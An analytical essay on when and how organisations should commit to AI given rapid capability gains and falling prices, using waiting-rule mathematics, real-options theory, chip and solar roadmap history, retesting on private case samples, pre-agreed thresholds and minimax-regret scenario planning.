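The best recent evidence on returns is a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues from May and June 2026. About 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, a similar share to a year earlier. Only 6% both credited AI with at least 5% of profit and described its value as significant, which was also unchanged. Yet the share of large organisations using AI agents widely in at least one part of the business had risen from 27% to 40%.

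A BCG survey of 152 chief executives at companies with revenues of at least $500 million had more positive results. Nearly nine in ten said they saw cost or revenue benefits from AI in targeted areas. Both results can be true, because a saving in one department may be too small to affect the whole company's profit. Both also depend on what respondents believe, and chief executives have reason to report success.

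Many consultants conclude that companies adopt AI too slowly. BCG blames execution, and Tara Balakrishnan of McKinsey writes that the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". The flat profit figures support them, because if capability were the main constraint, the share of companies that profit from AI should have risen in a year when models improved severalfold. Tinkoff and colleagues also found that nearly three-quarters of the most successful organisations had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. But the successful group had only 92 respondents, and companies that are already doing well may find it easier to reorganise.

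Consultants have a commercial interest in this explanation because they sell help with reorganisation, and some of their own data fit it poorly. In a Bain survey of 951 respondents, the most common barrier to AI progress was access to data and integration, named by 41%. But companies that met their targets were slightly more likely to name it than those that missed them (44% against 40%). Problems with data may therefore slow companies in general without explaining which ones succeed.

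The models' limits probably matter as well. OpenAI has the skills and the incentive to adopt agents quickly, yet its agents still fail to finish most of its researchers' longer tasks unaided. Part of the gap between individual and company gains may also arise because people overestimate their own gains. Eighty per cent of the people McKinsey surveyed said AI had made them more productive, but the developers in METR's early-2025 trial wrongly believed the same.

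On balance, slow adoption explains the weak returns better than poor forecasting of AI capability does. A company that had predicted every model release since mid-2025 would still have had to connect its data, reorganise its work and find out which tasks agents do reliably. Forecasting matters more when a company pays by usage, because the bill rises as soon as staff find the new models useful.

Frequent releases may slow returns too. Companies usually expect technology to pay back in seven to 12 months, but most respondents to a Deloitte survey said a typical AI project took two to four years to do so satisfactorily. Only 6% reported payback in under a year. A project that takes years to pay back will outlast many models. Clean data and a better-organised process can keep their value when the model changes, but work done to suit one model's quirks may have to pay for itself within months.

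## When does it pay to wait for a better system?

A company that expects better or cheaper AI soon could postpone its purchase. Scientists who needed long computer calculations faced the same choice in the 1990s, when computers doubled in speed about every 18 months. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) calculates when a researcher with a fixed budget would finish sooner by waiting to buy a faster machine. The paper is partly a joke, but its mathematics is sound.

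### Waiting for a faster machine

Suppose a job takes W months on today's machine and the speed of new machines doubles every T months. After a delay of s months, a new machine is 2^(s/T) times as fast, so the job is finished after

s + W × 2^(−s/T) months.

Each extra month of delay adds one month to the first term. It also shortens the second term, by (ln 2/T) × W × 2^(−s/T) months. Waiting helps as long as that saving is more than one month, so the best delay is the one at which the saving equals exactly one month:

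best delay = T × log₂(W × ln 2/T)

Waiting saves time only if W, the job's running time on today's machine, is greater than T/ln 2, or about 1.44 times the doubling time T. When speed doubles every 18 months, the threshold is 26 months, and a researcher should start any shorter job at once. For a job of 41.2 months, the best delay is a year. The new machine then needs 26 months, so the job finishes after 38 months, about three months sooner than if it had started immediately. For any job longer than 26 months, the best time to start is when a new machine could finish it in 26 months.

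Buying a machine now can still be the right choice even if it soon looks outdated. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a 2001 astronomy text that cites the rule, says that processor speeds quadrupled soon after the parallel computer it describes was completed. By the rule, the purchase was still right if the planned work took less than 26 months.

Andrew Kennedy made a similar calculation for space travel in 2006. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017), he assumed that travel speeds would grow by 1.4% a year and found that a crew could reach Barnard's Star in about 712 years at the earliest. A later, faster ship would overtake a crew that left too soon.

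In January 2024, Mollick applied the idea to AI in *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, published in One Useful Thing. He had helped design a board game that led teams through inventing new products. After GPT-4 came out, he built a tool that produced a few dozen ideas in minutes, and concluded that he could have waited instead of working on a better version of the game.

A reader replied that a starship can't change its engine on the way, but an AI project can adopt each new model as it appears. If the researcher with the 41.2-month job could keep upgrading at no cost, they would finish in under 25 months by starting at once, compared with 38 months by waiting a year and then keeping one machine. Waiting for a faster system therefore makes sense only when it is hard to upgrade after starting.

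METR's doubling time of 3.6 months can't be used as T in this formula, because it measures growth in the difficulty of tasks models can complete, not in how fast they work. T should be the time it takes for the whole team's speed to double. If AI doubled a team's speed every 12 months, the threshold would be 17 months, which is longer than most projects.

### Waiting for a lower price

Companies buying AI often care more about cost than about the finishing date. Suppose a purchase costs C today, its price falls at a continuous rate g per month, and each month of delay forgoes a benefit B. The total cost of buying after s months is

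C × e^(−gs) + B × s

The price falls by g × C × e^(−gs) a month, and waiting pays as long as this is more than B. The two are equal when

best delay = ln(gC/B)/g

For example, a company might want AI to summarise and index its archive. The job would cost $1 million today, and the index would save $100,000 a month in staff time. With the 13-fold yearly price fall that Roodman and Bye measured, g is (ln 13)/12, or 0.214 per month. The best delay is ln(2.14)/0.214, or about 3.6 months. It cuts the total cost, including the savings lost while waiting, by about 18%, to $823,000.

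| Delay | Price paid | Benefit forgone | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 months | $652,000 | $200,000 | $852,000 |
| 4 months | $425,000 | $400,000 | $825,000 |
| 6 months | $277,000 | $600,000 | $877,000 |
| 12 months | $77,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,277,000 |

Missing the best date by a month or two costs little. But a company that waits a year to get the full 13-fold price reduction ends up 28% worse off than if it had bought at once. If the index would save more than about $214,000 a month, waiting never pays, because even in the first month the company would lose more in savings than it would gain from the lower price.

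Faster price falls don't justify much longer delays. In the example, the purchase pays for itself in ten months (C/B). The best delay is never more than 1/e, or 37%, of this payback period, whatever the value of g. Here that is 3.7 months. When prices fall very fast, most of the saving comes early, so waiting longer saves little more.

Waiting can be pointless, however, when prices fall more slowly. The price of performance that models first achieved two years ago falls 4.7-fold a year. At that rate, the best delay is two months, which saves less than 3%. If the price falls more slowly than about 3.3-fold a year, the company should buy immediately. *The Price of Progress* found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on a science exam but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A company with a simple job therefore has little reason to wait.

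Waiting for a lower price also saves money only if the company still wants the same performance when it buys. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks is rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. A company that waits and then chooses the newest frontier model may pay more.

The formula applies only to costs that a company pays once or fixes by contract. If a service charges for use at current prices, a company that starts now still benefits from later price cuts, so it should start as soon as a month's benefit exceeds a month's cost.

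### Waiting to find out more

Both calculations assume that the future rate of improvement is known. When it isn't, a company may gain by waiting to see how fast systems improve before it commits. Economists call the right to invest later a *real option*, by analogy with a financial option, which lets its owner buy a share at a fixed price but doesn't oblige them to.

Pindyck (1990) gives a simple example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%. At an expected price of $100, the factory's output is worth $1,100, so investing now yields an expected profit of $300.

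The firm could instead wait a year and build only if the price rises. The factory would then be worth $1,650, for a profit of $850. The price has a one-half chance of rising, and the profit comes a year later, so its value today is 0.5 × 850/1.1, or $386. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more than investing now, even though investing now is profitable. Building immediately would be better only if the factory cost less than $642, because the lost year of sales would then outweigh the risk of a bad investment.

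Waiting is better here only because the firm cannot get its money back. Suppose it could return the factory next year for a full refund. It would keep the factory if the price rose and return it if the price fell. Investing now would then be worth $414, more than the $386 from waiting. With these numbers, a refund of $740 or more would remove the advantage of waiting.

Irreversible commitments need a higher expected return than reversible ones. A monthly AI subscription needs to be worth only slightly more than it costs, because the company can cancel it. A three-year licence or a round of redundancies should have an expected return well above its cost. Klarna, for example, could reverse its reliance on AI for customer service only by hiring again. Pindyck also notes that hiring is partly irreversible, because recruiting, training and dismissing people are expensive.

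How large the surplus should be depends mainly on uncertainty. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, which became a journal article in 1986, derived a rule for a project whose value, V, drifts randomly while its cost, F, stays fixed. Their opening example is a canal through the Everglades, which a government can always postpone but can never undo. If the project's value is as likely to rise as to fall on average, with no expected growth, the best policy is to invest once V reaches

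F × ε/(ε − 1), where ε(ε − 1) = 2r/σ²

Here r is the interest rate, σ is the typical size of a yearly change in the project's value, and ε is the positive solution. If r and σ² are both 0.02, then ε is 2 and the firm should wait until the benefits are worth twice the cost. A σ² of 0.02 means yearly changes of about 14%, less than the 20% that McDonald and Siegel give for the stock market. With changes of 50% a year and an interest rate of 5%, the benefits would have to be 4.3 times the cost. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed the theory at length in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

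Such high thresholds depend on the opportunity still being there later. McDonald and Siegel also consider an innovator who may lose everything if a rival brings out a better or cheaper product first. They add the yearly rate of this risk to the interest rate in the formula. If such a loss is expected once every two years on average, the threshold in the last example falls from 4.3 times the cost to 1.6 times. In a market with room for only one firm, a firm that waits may lose the market.

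### The costs that don't fall

In the archive example, the whole $1 million cost fell with model prices. Real projects also need staff to clean data, connect systems, write tests and train users, and the cost of that work doesn't fall in the same way. Suppose it makes up half of the $1 million. The other $500,000 still falls 13-fold a year, initially by about $107,000 a month. That is barely more than the $100,000 monthly benefit lost by waiting, and the fall soon slows. The best delay shrinks from 3.6 months to about nine days, and the saving from $177,000 to about $1,000. If less than $468,000 of the cost falls with model prices, the company should start at once.

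This probably describes many business projects better than the original example does. Waiting for a lower price makes sense for large, one-off jobs where computing is most of the cost, such as processing an archive.

Lost customers can have the same effect. If a delay let competitors take business worth another $114,000 a month, the cost of waiting in the original example would pass $214,000, the level at which waiting never pays.

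### Learning by use

A company can learn from news reports how good the latest model is, but not how well its own staff and data will work with it. Pindyck makes this distinction in another paper, on projects of uncertain cost such as the nuclear power plants of the 1980s. The price of materials changes whether or not a firm builds anything, so the firm can learn about it by waiting. But the firm finds out how much time and effort a project takes only as the work proceeds.

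Mollick calls the danger of waiting a "learning trap". He says he could get an AI to help him develop games only because he had spent years building them himself.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying AI fully, waiting, and running a pilot, a limited trial that teaches the company how to use AI before it commits. In the paper's model, the yearly gain from AI is proportional to the quality of the available AI models multiplied by the company's ability to use them. Full deployment earns money immediately, but the installed system benefits from only part of later improvements unless the company pays to rebuild it.

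The table gives the value of each choice when model quality is 1 today, in Tewari's invented units:

| Expected model quality next period | Share of improvement captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

When expected quality is 1.8, deploying is the best choice if the system can capture at least about 48% of the improvement. A system that lets the company swap models could therefore justify an early commitment that a rigid one could not. Faster progress makes every choice more valuable, but with a rigid system it helps the pilot most, so it can be a good reason both to start experimenting and to put off full deployment.

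A pilot's value depends heavily on how much the company learns from it. Tewari assumes that the pilot raises the company's ability to use AI by half, which is generous for a limited trial. If it raised that ability by only a quarter, with everything else unchanged, its value would fall to about −0.045, and waiting would be the best choice in the table's first case. The most useful lessons are the ones that will still apply to later models, such as which data the company can use, how to judge the output and which cases need a person. Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so they don't show how often pilots are worthwhile in practice.

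### If prices stop falling

*Simulations* (2012), a physics text that gives the same waiting rule for computers, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. AI prices could also stop falling. If they stopped just as the company with the archive began its 3.6-month wait, the company would lose $355,000 in benefits and gain nothing. If prices fell as expected, it would save $177,000. On those figures, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a halt is below one in three.

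The company could limit its loss by checking prices each month and buying if they stopped falling. But prices drop in steps, when developers release new models or cut their rates, so one month without a change is weak evidence that the trend has ended. The date of the next price cut can matter more than the average yearly decline. If the price of the $1 million job will halve in three months, waiting saves $500,000 and costs $300,000. If the same cut is six months away, waiting costs $600,000, which is more than it saves, so the company should buy now.

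## Which planning methods suit a fast-changing technology?

A company can act without a forecast by checking prices each month and buying once they stop falling. Other industries have planned around exponential trends for decades, with well-documented examples in computer chips and solar power.

### The chip industry's shared roadmap

A new generation of chips needs new optics, chemicals and measuring instruments, which different companies take years to develop. If one is late, the others may be unusable. American chip makers dealt with this by agreeing on a common schedule. Spencer and Seidel (2004) describe its origins in *International Technology Roadmaps*. Both worked at SEMATECH, a consortium of US chip companies that held the first planning workshops in 1987 and 1988.

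In 1992, Gordon Moore chaired a workshop with about 200 people from companies, universities and government. The organisers started with a table that extended past trends to 2007 in steps of three years. The smallest features on a chip were to shrink from 0.5 to 0.1 micrometres, and the capacity of a memory chip was to grow a thousandfold. Eleven working groups then worked out what their parts of the chipmaking process would have to achieve at each step. Because a change in one part affected the others, the groups compared results and revised them until they agreed.

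The roadmap also divided up the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon, which was to be $4.00 in 1992 and $3.50 in 2007. It allotted 35% to lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. Makers of lithography equipment therefore knew that, if the share stayed constant, they would have $1.40 per square centimetre to work with in 1992 and about $1.23 in 2007.

The 1994 edition assumed that complexity would keep growing fourfold every three years, or doubling every 18 months. Many experts doubted this, but nobody could agree on how to model a slowdown, so the assumption stayed. The schedule was almost the same as the earlier edition's, and both gave 0.1 micrometres for 2007.

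Mollick, who wrote his first academic paper on Moore's law, argues in One Useful Thing that the law described a process more than a technology. In his account, expectations of growth became targets, and they came true because so many people worked towards them. Chip companies did use an industry roadmap to set their development plans, but it is hard to tell how much of the progress the roadmap caused without a similar industry that had none for comparison.

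A target also had to make economic sense. In 1991, a workshop for a government advisory committee drew up a plan to produce a one-gigabit static memory chip by 2000. The industry generally thought this was possible but questioned whether it was worth the money. The 1992 roadmap scheduled the same chip for 2004.

The roadmap became international in the late 1990s, and its final edition came out in July 2016. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation* (2016) still gave its purpose as finding future obstacles early enough for companies and researchers to work on them together. But according to HPCwire, that edition forecast that the traditional shrinking of transistors would stop being economical in 2021, although the edition maintained that Moore's law would continue for some time. A successor with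 a broader scope, IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems*, had already begun in May 2016. Once shrinking transistors was no longer economical, a schedule built around it left companies and researchers with much less to coordinate.

### Solar forecasts that kept falling short

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a yearly outlook that many planners rely on. Its editions from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would install between one and five gigawatts of solar power in 2015. The world actually installed 50 gigawatts that year, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) by Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism unit. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*, the 2010 edition projected a total of 294 gigawatts by 2030, which the world passed more than a decade early.

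*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a pattern in the IEA's errors. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, but it didn't correct the growth rate and projected that installations would stay at about that level. The IEA says its scenarios assess where current policies lead and are not forecasts. That may be true, but a company that used them to plan its factories would have been just as wrong.

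Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed the outlooks from 1993 to 2022. They report in pv magazine that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar were far too low. They have a stake in the argument, since they publish much higher solar projections. But the contrast is plausible, because a small source of energy can grow tenfold without much effect on the total.

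Another option was to extend the curve, which the IEA considered in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, written after its 2018 outlook. Annual solar installations had grown by an average of 27% over five years, reaching 97 gigawatts in 2017, but the IEA doubted that this growth could continue. The table compares the extended curve with figures from the IEA and the research company BloombergNEF, as reported in Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026).

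| Year | 27% growth from 2017 | Actual or latest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 656 GW | 634 GW installed |
| 2026 | 834 GW | 547 GW (IEA), 556 GW (BloombergNEF) |
| 2030 | about 2,170 GW | 632 GW (IEA), 658 GW (BloombergNEF) |

The simple curve's forecast of solar installations was only 3% too high eight years ahead, but about 50% too high a year later, because installations are falling for the first time in over a decade. China, which installed more than 60% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025, now makes producers sell their power at market prices, which are far below what they used to get.

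Professional forecasters did not predict the size of the fall either. As late as August, BloombergNEF expected 649 gigawatts for 2026, and in November it cut its forecast for the third time that year, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). The IEA had warned years earlier that cheap panels would not guarantee growth, because midday power loses value as more solar comes onto the grid. It was right about this effect, but anyone who acted on the warning at the time would have missed a more than sixfold rise in yearly installations.

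### Were chips and solar easier to plan around?

Chip development was much slower than AI development. A 15-year roadmap covered ten doublings, which AI time horizons would complete in three years at METR's latest rate. The companies that wrote the roadmap also controlled the trend, and they could agree on a target because they measured it in micrometres and dollars. AI developers keep their methods secret from each other, and their customers have no say in the schedule. Mollick thinks the developers' shared goal of human-level AI may be self-fulfilling, like Moore's law. If so, that is a reason to expect progress to continue, but customers can't use it to predict what next year's model will do.

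Growth in solar power depends more on government policy than growth in AI capability has so far, so a policy change can stop it within a year. In other ways, solar is easier to plan for than AI. A kilowatt-hour is the same product at any price, and a panel bought in 2015 still produces electricity after better ones come out. A power company that has bought too few panels can add more. Each generation of AI can do different work from the last, so a firm that guesses wrong may have to reorganise its staff as well as buy more AI.

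### Designing for the next model

One response is to build a product that today's models can't support well, and have it ready when a better model arrives. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which sells the models such products would need, gave start-ups this advice in a 2024 podcast interview. He warned that OpenAI's next model would overtake products that only made up for the current model's faults.

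Whether designing for the next model works depends on the success rate the product needs. On METR's curve, with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, a model succeeds 35% of the time at a task twice as long as its 50% horizon. Once the horizon has doubled twice, which takes seven months at the latest rate and 14 at the older one, the success rate is 65%. Reaching 90% takes about 4.7 doublings in total, or between 17 and 33 months. The method therefore suits a product whose users check each result, such as a tool that drafts code, but not one that has to be right nearly every time.

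The timing can also go wrong. A start-up that had counted on an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, as some people expected, would have had to pay its staff for another six months, until Opus 4.6 came out.

### Retesting models on the organisation's own work

A firm can test how well new models handle its own work by running each one on a fixed sample of past cases, as Uber does with old code changes. An insurer could use closed claims whose correct outcome it knows. The firm should keep the sample private so that model developers can't train on it.

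Suppose the sample has 400 claims, and the old model gets 320 right (80%) and the new one 340 (85%). Both models handled the same claims, so the insurer can compare them claim by claim. If the new model corrects 40 of the old one's mistakes and makes 20 new ones, the five-point difference is 2.6 times its standard error. The evidence would be much weaker if the models had handled different claims, because the same difference would be only 1.9 times its standard error and could fairly easily be chance. The insurer can also read the 20 new mistakes, which may matter more than the average if they involve large payments.

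The strongest advocates of this kind of measurement distrust forecasts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about superintelligence, argue in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology that effort spent on prediction will be misdirected unless people get much better at measuring the present. They plan to turn their agent leaderboard into an early-warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform work in a particular field.

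A test on old cases covers only work the organisation already does and can mark, so a firm could fail to notice when a model makes a new kind of service possible.

### Keeping models replaceable

Retesting is useful only if the firm can act on the result. In an article for IMD, Yaziji recommends standardising the interfaces between systems and leaving the choice of tools open. Departments could then use different AI products as long as data passes cleanly between them. For example, a claims system would send each claim to a model in a fixed format and expect a fixed format back, so the firm could change the model without changing the rest of the system.

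He would go further and give each department a budget to divide between people and AI as it sees fit. Head office would judge the results and keep control of security, ethics and finance. To show what central control can lead to, he describes a marketing department that used ChatGPT for six months despite a company-wide ban. It had asked for approval in January, and the IT department had promised an answer in the third quarter.

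Yaziji gives no data on whether firms organised this way do better, and he accepts that they would have redundant and incompatible systems. The case for replaceable models is stronger than the case for his whole scheme. Prices fall fastest for buyers who keep switching, and in Tewari's model, deploying early can be justified if the system captures enough of later improvements. But even with a fixed format, instructions written for one model may work badly with another, so each switch still needs testing.

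### Shorter and rolling commitments

In a rolling plan, managers look a year ahead but revise the plan every few months and commit money only until the next revision. The chip industry's roadmap worked similarly over a longer timescale. Spencer and Seidel concede that a roadmap is out of date as soon as it is written, and the industry revised its own after two years, at a cost of about $1 million a year.

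For chips, a two-year revision cycle covered about 1.3 doublings. Covering the same number of doublings for AI would mean a revision every five months at the latest rate, or every nine months at the older rate. This fits the earlier finding that METR's trend supports a single estimate only about six months ahead.

Spending that depends on use needs more frequent checks. Uber used up its annual budget for AI coding tools in four months. If it spent the money evenly, a quarter was gone by the end of January, when a monthly review would have taken place, and three-quarters was gone by the end of March, when the first quarterly review would have been due.

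Short commitments can also be expensive, because a supplier may charge more for a one-year contract than for each year of a three-year one, and can raise its price at every renewal. Yaziji suggests that each department should reorganise at the pace of change in its own field, which he thinks might be monthly for marketing and yearly for managing buildings. Those figures are guesses, but a single timetable would probably make some departments reorganise too often and others too late.

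### Thresholds agreed in advance

Managers can also decide now what they will do if a measurement crosses a threshold. For the threshold to be usable, they need to specify the test, the level, the action and the person responsible. For example, the insurer might agree to try AI on real low-value claims once a model gets at least 95% of 400 test claims right, and then does the same on 400 new ones. A model whose true accuracy is 93% would pass the first test by luck about 7% of the time, but both tests only about 0.5% of the time.

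Writing the threshold down makes it harder to move. Mollick observes that AI has crossed several lines that once seemed to separate it from people, such as creativity, and that many people responded by changing their expectations and pointing to what it still couldn't do. A manager who dislikes a project could likewise raise the threshold after seeing the test results, and one who has just seen an impressive demonstration could lower it.

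Since 2023, leading AI developers have published safety policies that set capability thresholds, such as a model being able to give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, and name the stricter safeguards that apply once a model crosses them. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, although it had not established that it had. A threshold can therefore be useful even when the measurement is uncertain, if the policy specifies what to do in case of doubt.

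Vague thresholds are less useful, because people can disagree about whether a company has reached them, as Cotra and Anthropic do about faster AI research. Companies also set these thresholds themselves and can relax them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that reaching a capability threshold is necessary for a large effect on the world but not always sufficient. For the insurer, 95% accuracy would justify starting a trial but not dismissing its claims staff.

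### Planning for several futures

For commitments that can't wait for a threshold, Mollick recommends *scenario planning*, in which an organisation describes a few futures and examines how its strategy would do in each. His four futures are a plateau in AI capability, linear growth, exponential growth, and artificial general intelligence, which he describes as AI that outperforms people at every task. He wrote this in about mid-2024, when he found that very few organisations were seriously planning for continued improvement, even though many plan a decade ahead. He has taught scenario planning many times, but offers no evidence that firms that use it make better decisions.

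Planners who have a set of scenarios still need a rule for choosing between options. One rule that needs no probabilities is *minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. The regret of an option in a given scenario is the difference between its result and the best result available in that scenario. Planners using the rule choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

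Suppose an insurer can sign a fixed three-year contract for AI claims processing, sign a new contract each year, or wait. The table shows invented savings over the three years, in millions of dollars, for three rates of AI progress.

| | Progress stalls | Triples yearly | Grows tenfold yearly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed three-year contract | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Yearly contract | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
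| Wait | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

If progress stalls, the fixed contract is best because it starts at once and comes with a discount. If AI grows tenfold a year, waiting is best because the insurer can build a simpler system around a much better model. In that case, the fixed contract saves four million less than waiting. The yearly contract never saves over one million less than the best choice, so the rule selects it.

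The result depends on the figures. If yearly renewals and model changes cost the insurer over $1 million more than the table allows for, waiting has the smaller maximum regret.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which option the rule selects. Suppose the insurer considers building its own system, which would lose three million if progress stalled, save three million if AI tripled yearly and save eight million if it grew tenfold. The largest regret of building is six million, so the rule does not select it. But the best result under tenfold growth is now eight million, which raises the largest regret of the yearly contract to three million, while that of waiting stays at two million. The rule now selects waiting, although neither waiting nor the contract has changed. Managers should therefore leave out options they would never seriously consider.

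Minimax regret also gives an unlikely future as much weight as a likely one. If the insurer is willing to state probabilities, it can compare average savings instead. The fixed contract then beats the yearly one only if the chance of a stall is above 80%, and waiting beats the yearly one only if the chance of tenfold growth is above about 56%. Both figures assume that the other two futures are equally likely. Few people could defend a probability that high for either future, which is a better argument for the yearly contract than minimax regret is.

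### Will slow adoption leave enough time?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that organisations need to prepare for sudden change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) separates the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They see no need for drastic policies and recommend resilience, the ability to cope with problems as they arise.

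They stress that this doesn't depend on AI progress slowing, since they expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. When AI 2027's forecasters asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. They think detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. As evidence, they point to an essay Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. Its predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong.

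That is a good reason to distrust long stories about the future, but Mollick means his scenarios only to test a plan, and he doesn't say which of them will happen. He also agrees that organisations have hardly begun to use existing AI, and he expects years of disruption from it even if progress stops.

The two sides disagree more about how much the speed of AI progress should matter to a planner. The flat profit figures in McKinsey's survey support Narayanan and Kapoor. But slow adoption across an economy doesn't protect an individual firm. Uber's costs rose within months, while most companies had barely changed how they worked.

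Narayanan and Kapoor now call for more than ordinary adaptation. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended their "AI as normal technology" framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI starts to improve itself. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and wrote that adapting would require "dramatic institutional change". They still think that people and organisations, more than the models, will set the pace. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind AI 2027, rejects this and argues that advanced AI will not be slow to spread.

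Narayanan's keynote also contains an argument from regret. Someone who expects AI to replace all human work might try to get rich quickly instead of learning new skills. If AI turns out to amplify people's abilities, that person will have wasted perhaps the best time in history to build skills. The argument leaves out the opposite regret, that of someone who spends those years on skills that AI then makes worthless.

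The insurer can choose a contract without settling the dispute. If slow adoption kept the insurer from using more than a threefold yearly improvement, the last column of its table would match the middle one. The largest regret would then be $0.5 million for the yearly contract, $1 million for the fixed one and $2 million for waiting.
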